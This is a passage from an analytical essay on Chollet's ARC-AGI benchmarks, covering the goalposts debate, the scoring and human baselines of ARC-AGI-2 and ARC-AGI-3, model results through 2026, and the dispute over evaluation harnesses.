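Like Chollet, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether o3 still qualified as an LLM. Chollet had drawn a related distinction in June. He complained that LLMs mostly do "static inference", in which a frozen model just answers the user's prompt (13:25), and contrasted this with Jack Cole's model, which retrained itself on every puzzle.

But o3 seems to fall on the LLM side of that distinction. OpenAI has never said that the model retrained itself during the test, and the accounts from December describe a fixed model that received a prompt, wrote a great deal of text and returned an answer. Chollet could exclude o3 from the LLMs only by adding a new rule that a model that reasons at length is not an LLM. He had not applied that rule in June, and on the same podcast Knoop had described chain of thought as a surprising ability that LLMs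 already had (1:00:58).

The relabeling charge is therefore largely right. "LLMs cannot adapt to novelty" had sounded like a claim about where the whole technology was heading. After o3, it applied only to models that answer without reasoning at length, which the labs were already moving on from. But Chollet openly told his readers that o3's new ability to adapt to novelty was real and important.

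### What ARC was supposed to measure

Another complaint concerns Chollet's claims about what ARC measures. In the abstract of his 2019 paper, he argued that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons between AI systems and people. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. On 6 January 2025, seventeen days after the o3 announcement, he wrote on Bluesky that people did not appreciate "how simple ARC-AGI-1 was". He wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but revealed "rather little" about how much it had or how close it was to a human.

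These statements don't fit together well. A test can detect an ability without measuring its extent, but Chollet promised measurement in the 2019 abstract. By that measure, a system that scores 87.5% where people average about 64% compares well with them, at least if one ignores the practice and computing it needed. In January 2025 Chollet denied that the score showed this.

Chollet's defenders can point out that he had called ARC imperfect before o3. He told Patel that some tasks were redundant, that others might resemble things already online, and that he planned a new version for later in 2024 (1:21:38). But these flaws would let a system pass by memorizing. They don't imply that passing without memorizing would be weak evidence of how close a system was to human intelligence, and he had said on the podcast that such a pass would probably be "a huge milestone".

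Chollet had also called the puzzles simple in June, and used their simplicity to make LLMs' failures look worse. That simplicity makes passing less impressive, but he emphasized this much more after o3 had passed.

Chollet did have reasons unrelated to o3 for lowering his opinion of the benchmark. In his December post for ARC Prize, he noted that simple programs that tried one rule after another had scored up to 50% years before, and that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could now reach 81% on the private tasks. If systems like these can do so well, ARC-AGI-1 cannot be a very good measure of human-like intelligence. Chollet had claimed too much for it in the 2019 abstract, and he would have been easier to defend in January if he had said so.

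## Does replacing a beaten benchmark move the goalposts?

In a December 2024 post for ARC Prize, Chollet denied that o3 was AGI and wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". ARC Prize has since released two new benchmarks, and AI systems have caught up with people on both. A fourth version is due in early 2027.

To a critic, replacing a beaten benchmark resembles what happened with game-playing programs. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, skeptics pointed to Go as the game that computers could not master, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Chollet's defenders can reply that he planned the second test before the first was beaten. He mentioned it on the podcast in June 2024, six months before o3, and in his December post he dated the work on it to 2022. By that December, ARC Prize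 had also started on a third version, before releasing the second. Still, someone who plans successors in advance might never be satisfied.

The standard is awkward to verify because it requires that no task of a certain kind exist. A single such task shows that AGI has not arrived, but no number of passed tests can show that it has, since someone may still think of a new task. In practice, people can treat the standard as a running bet that the skeptic loses if well-funded designers keep looking for such tasks and stop finding them.

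The technical report for the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". Replacing a beaten test is consistent with that definition. But the definition would become an excuse to keep making tests if "easy" gradually changed meaning, or if Chollet's account of LLMs stayed the same no matter what they passed.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It kept the colored grids but required more reasoning steps, such as applying several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the first version.

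Chollet had forecast that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the score of the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. This score fits the forecast but doesn't test it cleanly, because the released o3 was not the model that ARC Prize had tested in December.

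The same post gives the human average as 60%. That is consistent with Chollet's figure for a smart person, but his standard refers to regular humans, and a test with that average is not obviously easy for them. ARC Prize required only that two people solve each task within two attempts, and about nine or ten people usually tried each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, points out that the participants were not a representative sample and that ARC Prize seems to have described them elsewhere as STEM professionals.

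According to that post, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, at $1.90 per task. If 60% is the right baseline, the post's title was premature. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both grid benchmarks as effectively saturated. The strongest models therefore probably passed the human average that winter.

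The open competition took longer. In 2025 the best entry scored 24.03%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its cost at $0.20 per task. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The winning solutions are open source and run offline, so outsiders can inspect how they work, which they could not do with o3.

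For the contestants, the goalposts did move in one sense. Nobody won the 2024 grand prize for scoring 85% on the original puzzles, and the next year's contest required 85% on harder ones. ARC Prize later made the prize easier to win. In December 2024 it had promised to continue the competition until an efficient open solution reached 85%, but for 2026 it guaranteed the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best team regardless of score, a guarantee that Chen's result made unnecessary.

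ARC Prize also suspects that commercial models' scores on both grid benchmarks are inflated. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a lab could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, over millions of tasks. This closely matches the scenario Chollet described to Patel in June 2024. The report says that something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's usual colors for these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

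The trace is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because that material had been on GitHub for six years. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitation puzzles, or how much any such training raised its score. ARC Prize responded usefully by making the private games in its next benchmark unlike the public ones.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are reserved for the competition.

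If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI completes it in *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total score. An AI that completes only the first three, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, gets 6/15 × 25%, or 10%.

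This system counts only moves, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Chollet had complained about the cost of o3, but the new score doesn't include cost, which ARC Prize reports separately.

At launch the best model scored about 0.5%, and ARC Prize contrasted this with humans' ability to solve the games "100%" of the time. A commenter in lairv's discussion thread *ARC-AGI-3* relayed critics' objections that the baseline was the second-best human player on each level, that the players had signed up to solve puzzles, and that the squaring used in scoring heavily penalizes slow solutions. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the framing "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

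They were right about the 100%. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person scores much lower. OpenAI later estimated from the public gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize accepted part of the criticism. On 14 April 2026, it changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that baseline, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky human run should not define the baseline. Both changes made high scores easier for AI, so they are a poor example of making the benchmark harder to beat.

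The squaring also explains less of the low launch scores than critics thought. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median human's actions on a level, so under the revised rules any level a model finishes earns at least about (1/5)², or 4%, of its weight. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight, which shows that the models really were bad at these games in early 2026.

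### From under 1% to 100%

This did not last. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the software ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the provider adapter uses memory features that the model's maker offers.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
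| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The technical report had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency, on average, in private games the AI has never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra still cost far more than people do. If the run covered each of the 55 games once, the $18,817 bill comes to about $340 per game, while a human tester cost ARC Prize roughly $20.

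Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the open ARC-AGI-3 competition with another high score, 72.56%, though the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Comparing the three versions shows both how quickly AI is catching up and what has happened to the word "easy".

| Version | Time people need | Human results | Time until AI caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30 seconds per task | 64% average on public evaluation tasks | About five years |
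| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 minutes per task | 60% average | Within about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 minutes per game | At least 2 of 10 people finished each game | Just over five months |

A game contains several levels, so the times are not strictly comparable, and the first benchmark was never easy for everyone. But ARC Prize now has to give people longer tasks to find something that AI can't do, and people keep their advantage for months instead of years. It also had to try 414 candidate games on 486 people to get its 135 games. If Chollet's standard is that he can keep finding tasks that people can do and AI can't, he still meets it each time he launches a test, but by a smaller margin.

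### The harness dispute

The gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% renewed the debate over how a model gets its score. The focus had shifted from training data in 2024 to the software around the model.

In July, before Astra, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two features of the official harness caused GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used "compaction", in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and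 the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Those scores come from different games, and the public ones are easier, so OpenAI had not shown that its model was better. But comparing 13.3% with 38.3% is sound, because both scores come from the same model on the same games.

ARC Prize had good reasons for a common harness. It wanted to compare models on equal terms and to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built software for it. A team at Duke University had developed a harness using three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues,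 2026) went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. Such results show what a model can do with expert help rather than what it can do alone.

In his response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer, as long as the settings and the cost were reported. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

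This rule is much clearer than anything he offered Patel in 2024, and other people can check it. He also gave it before Astra appeared. When Astra then scored 99.9% with permitted settings, ARC Prize published that number on launch day, though a skeptic who wanted to protect his theory could have insisted on 62.7%.

Some journalists preferred the lower figure. Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% to the software in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and correctly warns against comparing it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But the headline goes too far. The like-for-like increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought, as the human testers could. The standard harness has the advantage of uniformity when comparing models, but the adapter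 is fairer when comparing models with people.

The choice of harness also matters less now than it did in September. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the easier public games.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, including the rate at which Astra makes things up. OpenAI said it was correcting them to reflect the available model. This is a separate reason for caution about OpenAI's own figures, but ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself.

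### What Chollet has conceded

Chollet's public position has changed since June 2024. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and says AI agents will transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy". On the podcast he had rejected Patel's premise that AI might automate nearly all remote work within five years. The report gives no date for this transformation, so it does not withdraw his forecast about the number of software engineers, but its tone is very different. ARC Prize (2025) had already ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs, but maintained that AGI would need new ideas.

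Chollet has not conceded that any of these systems is AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize said after Astra that it was not claiming AGI. He also still holds that LLMs depend on what they have stored. According to the technical report, a reasoning model can automate a field only if it already knows enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct.

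That theory is harder to refute than the one he defended in 2024. The games draw only on core knowledge and show the player when a level is complete, so they seem to meet both requirements. In that case the models should not have scored under 1% in March. If the models lacked some necessary knowledge in March, they must have acquired it by September, and nobody outside the labs knows whether they did so by practicing on similar games. The theory is compatible with either result. The report's wording also makes the theory harder to refute, since it switches between "LLMs" and "Large Reasoning Models" when it describes what these systems still cannot do.

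The older claim that LLMs do badly on the original ARC puzzles without test-time adaptation has held up better. The report says this was still true in March 2026. Astra's way of playing also fits Chollet's idea of program synthesis. ARC Prize observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for them. In July, Zeng and colleagues had needed a special harness to make models work like this. The technical report had predicted that the best ideas from such harnesses would end up inside commercial models, and Astra looks like an example.

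Yet Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", as Constantin notes. This suggests that a model can adapt without the long deliberation before each answer that Chollet treated as o3's great innovation. It does not mean that Astra answers immediately from memory, because it could still learn from one move to the next over a long game.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the test of invention

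ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

Whether this keeps to the 2024 standard depends on what kind of invention ARC Prize means. Ordinary people often invent things, such as a game to keep a child busy or a way to carry too many bags, so a test of that ability could be easy for them. But the technical report had already described the missing ability as efficient adaptation that produces "paradigm-shifting innovation", which hardly anyone can do. Faisal reports no commitment to make the new tasks easy for regular humans.

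Recent AI achievements make this question more pressing. In its December results, ARC Prize cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign of how far AI had come. It described such work as exhaustively working through open problems that somebody has already formalized. Like Chollet's reply to Patel about Gemini 1.5 and the rare language, this description treats an impressive result as something less than the missing ability. The description may be correct, but ARC Prize would have to say in advance what a system could do that would count as invention.

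If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for most people too, a low AI score could still be interesting, but it would not be evidence about whether anyone can still make tasks that are easy for regular humans and hard for AI.
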